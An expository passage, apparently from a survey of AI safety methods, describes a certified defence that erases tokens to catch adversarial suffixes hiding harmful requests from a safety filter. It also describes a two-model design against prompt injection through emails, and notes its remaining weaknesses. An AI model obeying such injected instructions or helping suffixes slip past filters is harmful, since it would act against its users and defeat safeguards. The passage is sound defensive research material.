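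In 2023, Aounon Kumar and colleagues offered a certificate against some adversarial prompts. An attacker may add meaningless text to a harmful request so that a safety filter misses it. For added endings of up to 20 tokens, their method removes between 0 and 20 tokens from the end of the prompt, runs the filter on each of the 21 versions, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One version is the original request, so the ending cannot hide a request that the filter would otherwise have caught. The guarantee does not cover a request that the attacker rewords, and it counts a request as harmful only if the filter flags it. The number of versions grows rapidly if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, since there are 161,700 ways to remove three tokens from a 100-token prompt.

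For agents, the strongest guarantees come from limiting what the model can do. An agent that reads emails may find an attacker's instructions in one of them, which is called prompt injection. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses two language models to prevent such instructions from taking control. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads the emails and extracts information, but cannot call tools. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against a security policy. For example, the policy might allow the agent to send a document only to people who already have access to it.

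Text in an email then cannot add a step to the program or make the interpreter break the policy. As in the Simplex architecture, this holds without any bound on either model's errors. But someone has to write the policies, and an attacker can still make the second model return a false summary, which the user may believe.
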